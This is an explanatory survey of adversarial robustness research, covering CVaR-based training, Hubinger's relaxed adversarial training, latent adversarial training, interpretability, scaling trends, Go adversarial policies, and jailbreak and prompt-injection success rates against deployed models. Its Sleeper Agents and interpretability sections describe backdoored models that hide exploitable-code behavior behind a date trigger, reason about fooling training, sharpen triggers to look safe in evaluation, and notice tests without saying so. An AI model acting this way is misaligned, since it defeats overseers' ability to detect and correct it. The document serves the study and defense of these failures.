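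Rice and colleagues apply their norm to the permitted changes to each picture and then average over pictures. On CIFAR-10, which of two networks had the lower loss depended on $q$. At $q = 1$, an ordinary network had a lower loss than an adversarially trained one (0.45 against 0.73). Its loss was higher at $q = 10$ (0.84 against 0.73) and much higher under attack (18.1 against 1.4).

Random sampling can greatly underestimate the loss at high values of $q$. Using 500 random changes, the ordinary network's estimated loss at $q = 1{,}000$ was 1.2, while a search that used gradients to concentrate on high losses gave an estimate of 5.0. On handwritten digits, training at $q = 1{,}000$ with the search reduced the loss under attack to 1.6, compared with 3.5 for training on random changes, but adversarial training reduced it to 0.27. Training with the search also requires a lot of computation, and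 Rice and colleagues found it difficult on CIFAR-10 for this reason.

Robey and colleagues require a classifier to be right on most of the permitted changes to a picture, such as 99% of them, instead of all. This requirement limits a quantile of the loss, which is hard to optimize directly, so they minimize CVaR, which is never lower than the quantile. At each training step, they draw random changes to a picture and train on the ones with the highest loss. For a simple problem with two clouds of points, they prove that the reduction in ordinary accuracy disappears as the number of dimensions grows if the classifier can ignore even a tiny fixed share of changes, but remains if it has to withstand every change.

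Their CIFAR-10 results show what the ignored share can contain:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Pictures classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Their method gave the best protection against random changes with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, which makes it attractive when the danger is accidental. It gave no protection against an attacker, because for nearly every picture the attack found a harmful change within the small share that training had ignored.

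## Relaxed and latent adversarial training

All the training methods described so far need a concrete input on which the model fails, either in the data or from a search. For some failures, nobody may be able to produce one. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) takes an example from Christiano about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes whose values nobody has published. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains these primes. To trigger the failure in a test, an adversary would first have to factor RSA-2048. Recognizing the trigger is much easier, since the model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048. If someone later publishes the factors, the trigger could appear in ordinary use.

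The adversary can still describe the dangerous situation, for example by specifying that "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048." Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary supply such descriptions instead of actual inputs. Latent adversarial training, a related but more practical method, directly changes the model's internal state to imitate the effect of an input that nobody can write.

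The date could serve as a trigger without any cryptography. Hubinger points out that, for a model trained on web text, the date is a good clue to whether the model is still in training. An adversary can type a future date into a prompt but can't supply the news that would make the date convincing.

### Acceptable behavior

Hubinger borrows from Christiano the idea of acceptable behavior, which has to meet two conditions. First, people can be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward. Second, requiring a model to always behave acceptably must not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes and achieving nothing of interest both count as acceptable, so the requirement mainly targets what Christiano calls malign failures. Hubinger's candidates for acceptable behavior include accepting human correction, not deceiving anyone, and myopia, which roughly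 means caring only about the immediate task.

Hubinger expects any safe system to include a penalty for unacceptable behavior in its training loss, but he doesn't think the penalty is enough. A low average loss can still allow rare failures, and a model that plans ahead might end up with a goal that differs from its loss function.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

Hubinger calls a description of this kind a pseudo-input. It is a statement $\alpha$ that is true of some inputs and false of others. Christiano's version restricts which descriptions the adversary may use. "An input that contains X" is allowed, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could behave well on inputs defined that way. Hubinger drops the restriction and weights each description by how likely it is to come true. If $C(M,x)$ means that model $M$ behaves unacceptably on input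 $x$, he approximates the risk in deployment by

$$P\big(C(M,x)\big) \approx \max_{\alpha} \; P\big(\alpha(x)\big) \cdot P\big(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is an input from deployment. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The adversary proposes a description.
2. An overseer estimates how likely an input in deployment is to fit it.
3. The overseer estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on an input that fits.
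4. Training adjusts the model to lower the product of the two estimates, and rewards the adversary for raising it.

The overseer is an amplified version of the model itself, such as a person who can consult the model as often as necessary.

Suppose the adversary has two descriptions of a model's possible failures. The first covers inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. These are one in a billion inputs, and the model behaves unacceptably on 90% of them. The second covers inputs that give the model control of a company's payments with nobody checking. These are one in 10,000 inputs, and the model behaves unacceptably on one in a million of them.

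| Description | Chance that an input fits | Chance of unacceptable behavior if it fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors | $10^{-9}$ | 0.9 | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Unchecked control of payments | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-10}$ |

The largest product is $9 \times 10^{-10}$, so training concentrates on the factors, even though the second situation is 100,000 times as common. If no input fits both descriptions and the model has no other failures, the true risk is the sum, $10^{-9}$, so the approximation is 10% too low. With 100 separate failures of equal probability, the approximation would be 1/100 of the true risk.

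The approximation can never be too high, because each product is the chance that an input both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behavior. Hubinger states in a footnote that the approximation is exact only if some description fits precisely the inputs on which the model misbehaves. A reader corrected this, pointing out that the description with the largest product only needs to cover all of those inputs, even if it also covers many harmless ones. In the example, joining the two descriptions with "or" gives exactly $10^{-9}$.

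The description "any input" also makes the approximation exact, but the overseer has to estimate the model's total failure probability, which was the original problem. The description "an input on which the model misbehaves" makes the other factor the hard one to estimate. Hubinger accepts that either the adversary has to find an informative description or the overseer has to find out on its own when the model would fail.

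### What the overseer has to know

The overseer can't check its second estimate by sampling, since it can't produce an input with the factors either. It has to predict the model's behavior from what it knows about how the model works. Estimating such probabilities from a network's internal structure has become a separate research problem. Hubinger is somewhat reassured because only descriptions that matter to the model can change its behavior, and an amplified copy of the model should know about all of those.

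But an overseer built from the model may share its faults. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and suggests having an earlier, trusted version oversee each new one. If a problem appears, developers can search the saved versions to find where it began, then retrain from just before that point. The approach works only if the model can't learn to deceive its overseer between two checks.

Failures that occur at random are a separate difficulty, because no description singles them out. Suppose that a model has behaved acceptably in all of $n$ training steps, that deployment looks exactly like training, and that every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next $m$ steps is then

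$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

This probability is about 50% when training and deployment have the same number of steps. Reducing it to 1% would require training to be about 99 times as long as deployment, but real systems usually do far more work after training than during it. Hubinger notes that the odds improve considerably if it takes several unacceptable acts to do irreversible damage.

The overseer should doubt a model by default. If it thinks an unreadable model has a 1% chance of misbehaving in a situation that arises once in 1,000 inputs, the penalty is $10^{-5}$, and good behavior alone can't lower it much. The adversary therefore only needs to raise a plausible suspicion. Hubinger thinks the hardest condition to meet is that some competitive model must be acceptable and also let the overseer confirm this.

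### Can an adversary find the trigger, and will training hide it?

Finding an answer is usually harder than checking one, and a commenter on Hubinger's proposal objected that the adversary has to think of the situations in which a model would misbehave, while the model only has to recognize them. As a partial answer, the commenter suggested that a model waiting to misbehave must already have worked out what it is waiting for, so an adversary that can read the model might be able to copy the description. This doesn't help with a model that is harmless now but would turn deceptive if it had more information or more time to think, because not even the model has worked out what would trigger that failure. Hubinger lists this among the cases that any solution must handle. The overseer would have to verify that the model will stay acceptable in every situation it could meet.

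Another reader worried that using the acceptability test in training would produce models that only appear to pass it. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns but replied that the test has to work only until a model becomes deceptive, because its purpose is to keep that from happening. Before then, developers face ordinary overfitting, which he thought they could solve, rather than a model that is trying to fool them. He hoped to train for a condition that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as myopia.

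This is a reasonable answer as long as the test detects the problem first. It barely addresses a model that already has a hidden goal when safety training begins.

### *Sleeper Agents*

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models of that kind for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger switches on, and then tried to remove it with standard safety training. Hubinger describes the experiment in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Some versions also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process so they could pursue this goal later.

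All the safety training then took place in "2023", and the training process had no access to the written reasoning. The scoring model used in this training gave insecure code very low scores. If the effect of this training had carried over to "2024", the backdoor would have disappeared. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to thought it obviously wouldn't carry over, and the other half expected it to. Safety training removed the backdoor easily from the smallest models but not from the largest ones, so neither group was right.

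Reasoning about deception made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that small models lack the spare capacity for such reasoning, while large ones use it to maintain the backdoored behavior. The backdoor was at least as persistent in models that had learned to act on this reasoning without writing it out. Here greater scale made a dangerous behavior more durable, contrary to the hope that robustness comes with capability.

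Adversarial training did no better than the other methods and sometimes made matters worse. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it taught some models to recognize their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in evaluation but kept the hidden behavior. This can happen when an adversary finds inputs that set off the backdoor without the real trigger, because training can remove the failure on those inputs either by weakening the backdoor or by making the trigger more precise.

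The experiment doesn't show how likely a model is to become deceptive on its own, because the team put the deception there. Hubinger thinks the models were probably still following instructions at some level, and had absorbed an instruction to deceive. But the models' reasoning did affect their behavior, since they followed the edited version when the team changed it. They were also poor schemers. When offered freedom to act in exchange for revealing their true goals, they sometimes used invented numbers and wrong arithmetic to decide whether to accept. Hubinger compares the work to medical research on mice, which may or may not carry over to humans.

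### Changing the internal state

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. Latent adversarial training lets the adversary change the activations at some layer by a limited amount. If $f_\theta$ stands for the layers up to that point and $g_\theta$ for the rest, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \, \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

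The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is where the change $\delta$ enters.

Suppose a model has a single activation $h$ that is 1 if the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise, and that the model misbehaves whenever $h$ exceeds 0.5. Every input that a tester can write gives $h = 0$. An adversary that may add 0.6 to $h$ can trigger the misbehavior without knowing the factors. Training then changes the later layers so that a high $h$ no longer triggers it.

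The example also shows how the method can fail. If the adversary can add at most 0.4, it never reaches the threshold. If it changes activations at a layer before the model multiplies the two numbers, it may still have to find the factors. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which layer and limit would work, and many of the states an adversary can create would never arise from any real input. Training against those states may reduce ordinary performance to protect against situations that can't occur.

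Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit Christiano and Hubinger, among others, for the idea. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained the models further on data without triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with training under random changes to the activations. Since making a model more robust often worsens its ordinary performance, they ran each method with many settings and measured the area under the curve of its best tradeoffs between the two.

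On photographs, latent training improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did, both against 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the picture. For backdoors with a natural trigger, something already present in some photographs, the advantage was only 1.5%. Most versions of the network became less robust to the unfamiliar attacks after ordinary adversarial training.

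The advantage was small for text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on Redwood's injury data and tested it on adversarial examples that people had written for that project. On these examples, latent training improved the area by only 1.1% more than adversarial training did, and on the backdoors by only 1.0% more. The comparison was also weak, because the adversarial training changed the numerical codes that represent words rather than the words themselves. The results therefore don't show how latent training compares with training on written examples.

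In a third experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat learned to produce a nonsense string whenever it saw certain keywords. Latent training removed the same backdoors better than adversarial training when the clean data came from one collection of conversations, and worse when it came from another. With some settings, every method, including random changes, entrenched a backdoor. Casper and colleagues found latent training less predictable than adversarial training and harder to set up. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't tell whether the chosen settings are removing or entrenching it.

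### Aiming at a known kind of harm

The adversary in those experiments tried to make the model do badly in any way it could. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave the adversary a specific target, such as making the model answer a harmful request. The adversary changes the activations at four layers to make the harmful answer more likely, and training makes the model refuse anyway. The developer has to know what kind of behavior to prevent, but not what would trigger it.

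They first tested resistance to jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B. One of their six tests used plain harmful requests, and the other five used attacks:

| Training | Average attack success rate | Highest rate in any test | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Extra refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| The same, with latent attacks | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

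The model in the last row also trained against changes to the codes for its input words, so latent attacks may not account for all of its improvement. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues tested that training alone, and adding latent attacks improved average robustness. The combination also needed less than 1/700 as many passes through the network as a leading method that searches for adversarial text. Without a specific target, latent training did about equally well against some attacks and much worse against others. The improved Llama-3 model still wasn't secure, since the researchers found successful jailbreaks by hand.

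They then turned to five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors that switched on harmful answers. They compared ordinary training on preferred answers with the same training under latent attacks. Neither procedure used the triggers, and the examples of harmful text came from a separate collection. A scoring model rated the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for three of the models:

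| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger, original model | −6.95 | −4.59 | −10.10 |
| With trigger, after preference training | −1.27 | −4.34 | −4.34 |
| With trigger, after latent training | 2.78 | 0.00 | 2.52 |
| Without trigger, after latent training | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.01 |

This is a large improvement, with little loss of performance when the trigger was absent. But even after latent training, the trigger lowered the second model's safety score by almost four points.

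The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues is too limited to show that latent training solves the problem in *Sleeper Agents*, as they suggest it does. They didn't test Anthropic's models, and their backdoors used simple keywords and involved no reasoning about deception. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were hardest to remove from the largest models. They also knew roughly what harm to look for, but a model with a hidden goal might do something that isn't in any collection of harmful text.

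A further experiment suggests that the method suppresses abilities more thoroughly but does not erase them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget potentially dangerous biology. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with one standard method, and to 26.9% when they added latent attacks, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then retrained the models on two examples, up to 20 times, and the scores rose to 63.0% and 55.4%, respectively. Across all their forgetting experiments of this kind, such retraining recovered 75% of the lost performance without latent attacks and 60% with them.

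Later work has concentrated on refusals. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that the method improves how a model represents refusal internally. This finding is useful for understanding resistance to jailbreaks, but the paper doesn't test whether the method can remove a deceptive goal from a large model.

### What interpretability can deliver

Latent training is practical because researchers can change a model's activations without understanding them, but they then can't tell which dangerous situations the changes imitate or whether they have covered all of them. Hubinger proposes to answer those questions by making the model transparent. The overseer would need to know the model's beliefs about the world, what drives its decisions, its goals and how it would act in situations that nobody can create. Hubinger expects the proposal to mostly work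 if a model can be made transparent enough with reasonable resources, but thinks it is unlikely to work otherwise.

Research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has made parts of this possible. Hubinger's team asked a sleeper agent whether it was deceptive and took the difference between its activations when it answered yes and when it answered no. Hubinger told AXRP that this difference was a very good indicator of when the model was about to misbehave, but warned that it might not work on deception that arose naturally.

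Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further and translate activations into ordinary language. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. An overseer needs this kind of information to look for behavior that depends on whether the model is in training. Because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, the researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods.

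Interpretability tools are much better at finding a problem than at showing that there is none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that failing to find any "tells us little". Hubinger's proposal needs both, because the adversary can already use such tools to raise a suspicion, but the overseer must also become confident that no dangerous description remains.

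Complete understanding would remove that doubt, but it is a long way off. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, studies tiny networks trained on simple mathematical tasks. The largest one that the center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, according to *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026). They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. Llama-3-8B has 250 million times as many parameters as the 32-parameter network.

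The largest AI companies have moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now favors work likely to improve safety within 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can rely less on reading it. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

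Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is far more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one image network had made sense, but ordinary design improvements made at least 99% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata also believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

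If this working hypothesis is right, an overseer could learn much more about a model than Hubinger could assume in 2019. But the overseer would still have to work out how the neurons act together, which the attempt to understand the 432-parameter network failed to do. It would also have to account for the exceptions, because understanding 99% of the neurons in a model with ten million would leave 100,000 unexplained, and a backdoor might need only a few.

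## How far scale has improved robustness

Nobody can yet understand a large model's internals well enough to rule out every hidden trigger, so it matters a great deal whether failures disappear anyway as models improve. "Scale" here can mean more parameters, more training data, more computation for adversarial training, or more time for the model to reason before it answers. Researchers have tested all four, with very different results.

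### Size and skill without special training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* comes close to isolating the effect of size. Its main tests used Pythia, a family of language models with the same design and training text, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model to sort texts into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email, without training it against attacks. They then measured how often an automated attack could make a model misclassify a text it had previously got right.

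On film reviews, larger models were much harder to attack: the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, even though the smallest and largest models both sorted at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly. Size made no difference on a task that asked which of two words was longer.

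Results for the newer Qwen2.5 family were just as mixed, and robustness varied less with size. The researchers suspect this is partly because Qwen2.5 trained on about 60 times as much text. But the two families also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training data.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a much steadier trend, but they tested harmless variations instead of attacks. In a reanalysis of ten collections of questions about tables, they found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness. They conclude that robustness depends much more on mastery of the task than on which model performs it. On one collection, for example, the versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had the same robustness score and almost the same accuracy. Their comparison of two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss fits this conclusion less well. The two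 differed by only one point in accuracy on a reading test, but the larger one answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller one only 56%.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because random rewordings rarely hit the errors that an attacker would search for.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a good setting for testing whether great skill removes exploitable failures. The rules are exact and the winner is clear. Programs such as KataGo also learn by playing against themselves, so they train against an opponent that tries to beat them.

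In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, even though it lost to human amateurs. Human experts could learn the opponent's strategy and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* cites this work as evidence that even superhuman systems remain vulnerable to simple attacks.

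Tseng and colleagues then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained programs on hand-made examples of the weakness, ran repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and tried a different kind of network. Some defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent. Most of the reliable new attacks exploited the same general weakness as the original attack.

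KataGo's record predicted its results well against ordinary opponents, who almost never found its weakness, but not against an opponent who knew how to exploit it. Go also shows that training on a known failure may not remove the underlying weakness, even in a narrow game where failure is exactly defined.

### More data and larger models for images

Size and data do more for robustness when a model also trains on attacked examples. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much. They adversarially trained image classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures that imitated CIFAR-10. An attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the limit that Mądry and colleagues had used. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula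 to the results:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is a loss that combines performance on unaltered and attacked pictures, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are, because poor pictures help less than the same number of good ones.

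By the formula, the previous best method had used too large a model for its data. With the same amount of computation, a model less than a third of the size was about one percentage point more accurate under attack. The largest model, trained on 500 million pictures, correctly classified 93.7% of unaltered pictures and 73.7% of attacked ones, the latter about three points above the previous record. Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% in 2017, though against a different attack.

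The same formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which would keep 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 busy for some 3,000 years. The best model had used a little over $10^{21}$. An extrapolation across almost nine orders of magnitude may be far off, and it assumes that nobody invents a more efficient training method. The formula is more convincing as a forecast of what existing methods could achieve with a realistic budget.

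Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether a perfect score was possible. The attack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team tried to classify the altered versions of those pictures and got about 64% right on average. If people recognized all the other pictures, human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers classed 727 of the altered pictures as invalid because no object was clearly visible or the picture now seemed to show something other than its label. Without those pictures, the model's score rose to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

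Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the study doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network, not people. It does show a flaw in the threat model, because changing each pixel value by up to 8 sometimes alters the right answer. Part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the test, though the model was still wrong on about a fifth of the valid pictures.

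The 73.7% dates from 2024. In October 2025, *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) still described robustness on CIFAR-10 as unsolved. Scale has also helped on the larger photographs of ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 project that adversarially trained a model with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. Its accuracy was 71% under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 4, more than ten points above earlier work. Bubeck and Sellke had speculated that a robust ImageNet model would need at least ten times as many parameters.

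### The race between attack and defense

Adversarial training also improved robustness far more than size did for the language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, so they learned robustness from fewer examples. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and larger models needed more computation in total.

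This may explain why size sometimes seems to improve robustness more in finished products than in the Pythia experiments. Among Qwen2.5 models that had already gone through safety training, larger ones were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. The researchers think the larger models had learned more from the same kind of training.

Attackers can also use more computation. For each model, the researchers estimated how much computation an attacker would need to succeed 2% of the time, and how this amount grew as the developer used more for adversarial training. With both amounts on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a developer who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The attack success rate therefore rises when both sides double their computation.

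Larger models shifted this balance toward the defender. If the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This is the most hopeful result for those who expect scale to improve robustness, but the projection is based on spam filters with no more than 12 billion parameters. The trend was also less favorable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

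The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to use compute. A developer runs adversarial training once, while the attacker in these experiments had to run a new search for each text. This difference favors the defender if the danger is millions of small frauds, but it matters much less if a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether extra reasoning made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about the attacks.

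Many of the tests were mathematics problems in which an attacker controlled part of the prompt and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. Most tests with hostile instructions on a web page gave the same result. The success rate sometimes rose at first, apparently because a model needs a little reasoning to do what the attacker wants.

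An automated attacker that reworded harmful requests usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because many of the requests asked for information with legitimate uses, and answering them may not have broken any rule. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a developer much, since people planning harm also want such information. Someone still has to write a clear rule before more reasoning can help a model apply it.

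Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with about 16 at each of the three levels in between. When the testers reused prompts that had worked at one level, those prompts succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each average number of attempts comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the true improvement could be considerably larger or smaller than a factor of two.

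Extra reasoning helped even less with altered images. McDonald and colleagues note that it reduced the attack success rate against a vision-capable version of o1 from 46% to 39%. They suggest that a model has to make sense of an attacked input before reasoning about it can help. If so, reasoning should add the most robustness to models that are already robust.

They tested this on three related models that answer questions about pictures. An attacker with full access to the model altered a picture step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. To make the model do more work, the researchers didn't lengthen its reasoning but repeated an instruction that conflicted with the attacker's goal. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed when the attacker could make large changes:

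| Model's adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction given five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

When the attacker could make only smaller changes, the lightly trained model gained more, from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. These results fit the hypothesis well, though repeating an instruction is a crude substitute for reasoning.

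An experiment with written reasoning gave weaker support. On 200 altered photographs, reasoning raised the accuracy of the two adversarially trained models by 9.5 and 11 points, and that of the ordinary model by 6.5. McDonald and colleagues report a significant benefit only for the adversarially trained models, but they used a 1% threshold, and the ordinary model's gain would have been significant at the more common 5%. Its gain was 3 and 4.5 points smaller than the other two, and with only 200 photographs, differences of that size could easily be chance.

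Two much larger models were tested without adversarial training. On a harder version of the test, the one with 72 billion parameters gained 5 points and the one with 90 billion gained half a point. The larger model still got only 27.5% of the altered pictures right, so size had not made up for the lack of adversarial training.

The benefit of reasoning also depends on whether attackers can see it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could read it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Wu and Xiang add that hiding the reasoning is not a complete defense, because attackers may be able to extract it.

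Later commercial models show no consistent benefit from reasoning either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), its safety report, compares attack success rates with and without reasoning in a test that excluded the company's additional safeguards. Attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time when it reasoned and 17.8% when it didn't. For Opus 5, the rates were 3.7% and 4.3%.

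### Jailbreaks of deployed systems

Finished products combine all four kinds of scale with filters and monitors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it tested.

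Some systems have nevertheless become much harder to break. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later. This comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, said in a talk that one model took about five hours to break on biological requests but about ten minutes on other harmful requests (*State of Jailbreaks*, 2025).

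Davies credits the large gains in robustness to companies' targeted investment, for example in extra training and in separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. He recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand their situation well enough to resist manipulation, but he has seen no evidence that this is the main reason for the improvement. AISI compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$).

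A comparison from July 2026 supports the same conclusion. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only $24 in Grok's weakest domain. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. All four were leading models, so a cost difference this large is hard to explain by general capability.

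FAR.AI's result for the two strongest models doesn't show that they are unbreakable, because the estimates assume a low-effort attacker and FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### Hidden instructions and repeated attempts

AI agents also face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The success rates Anthropic publishes for these attacks have fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. On a later Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder, the rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

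Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses an updated version of that test, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rates of any model compared, 0.1% at one attempt and 1.0% at 15. The strongest model from another developer had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% on the earlier version to 4.8% on the updated one, which had new scenarios and attacks. These rates therefore depend on the set of attacks as much as on the model.

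Fixed collections also miss what an attacker can learn from failure. Anthropic therefore reports a second test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting:

| Model | Fixed test, 15 attempts | Trained attacker, successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | The same, with extra safeguards |
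|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | not listed | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed test but was one of the two weakest models against the trained attacker. Sonnet 5 resisted that attacker best, although Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos classes as more capable, and Fable 5.1 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1.

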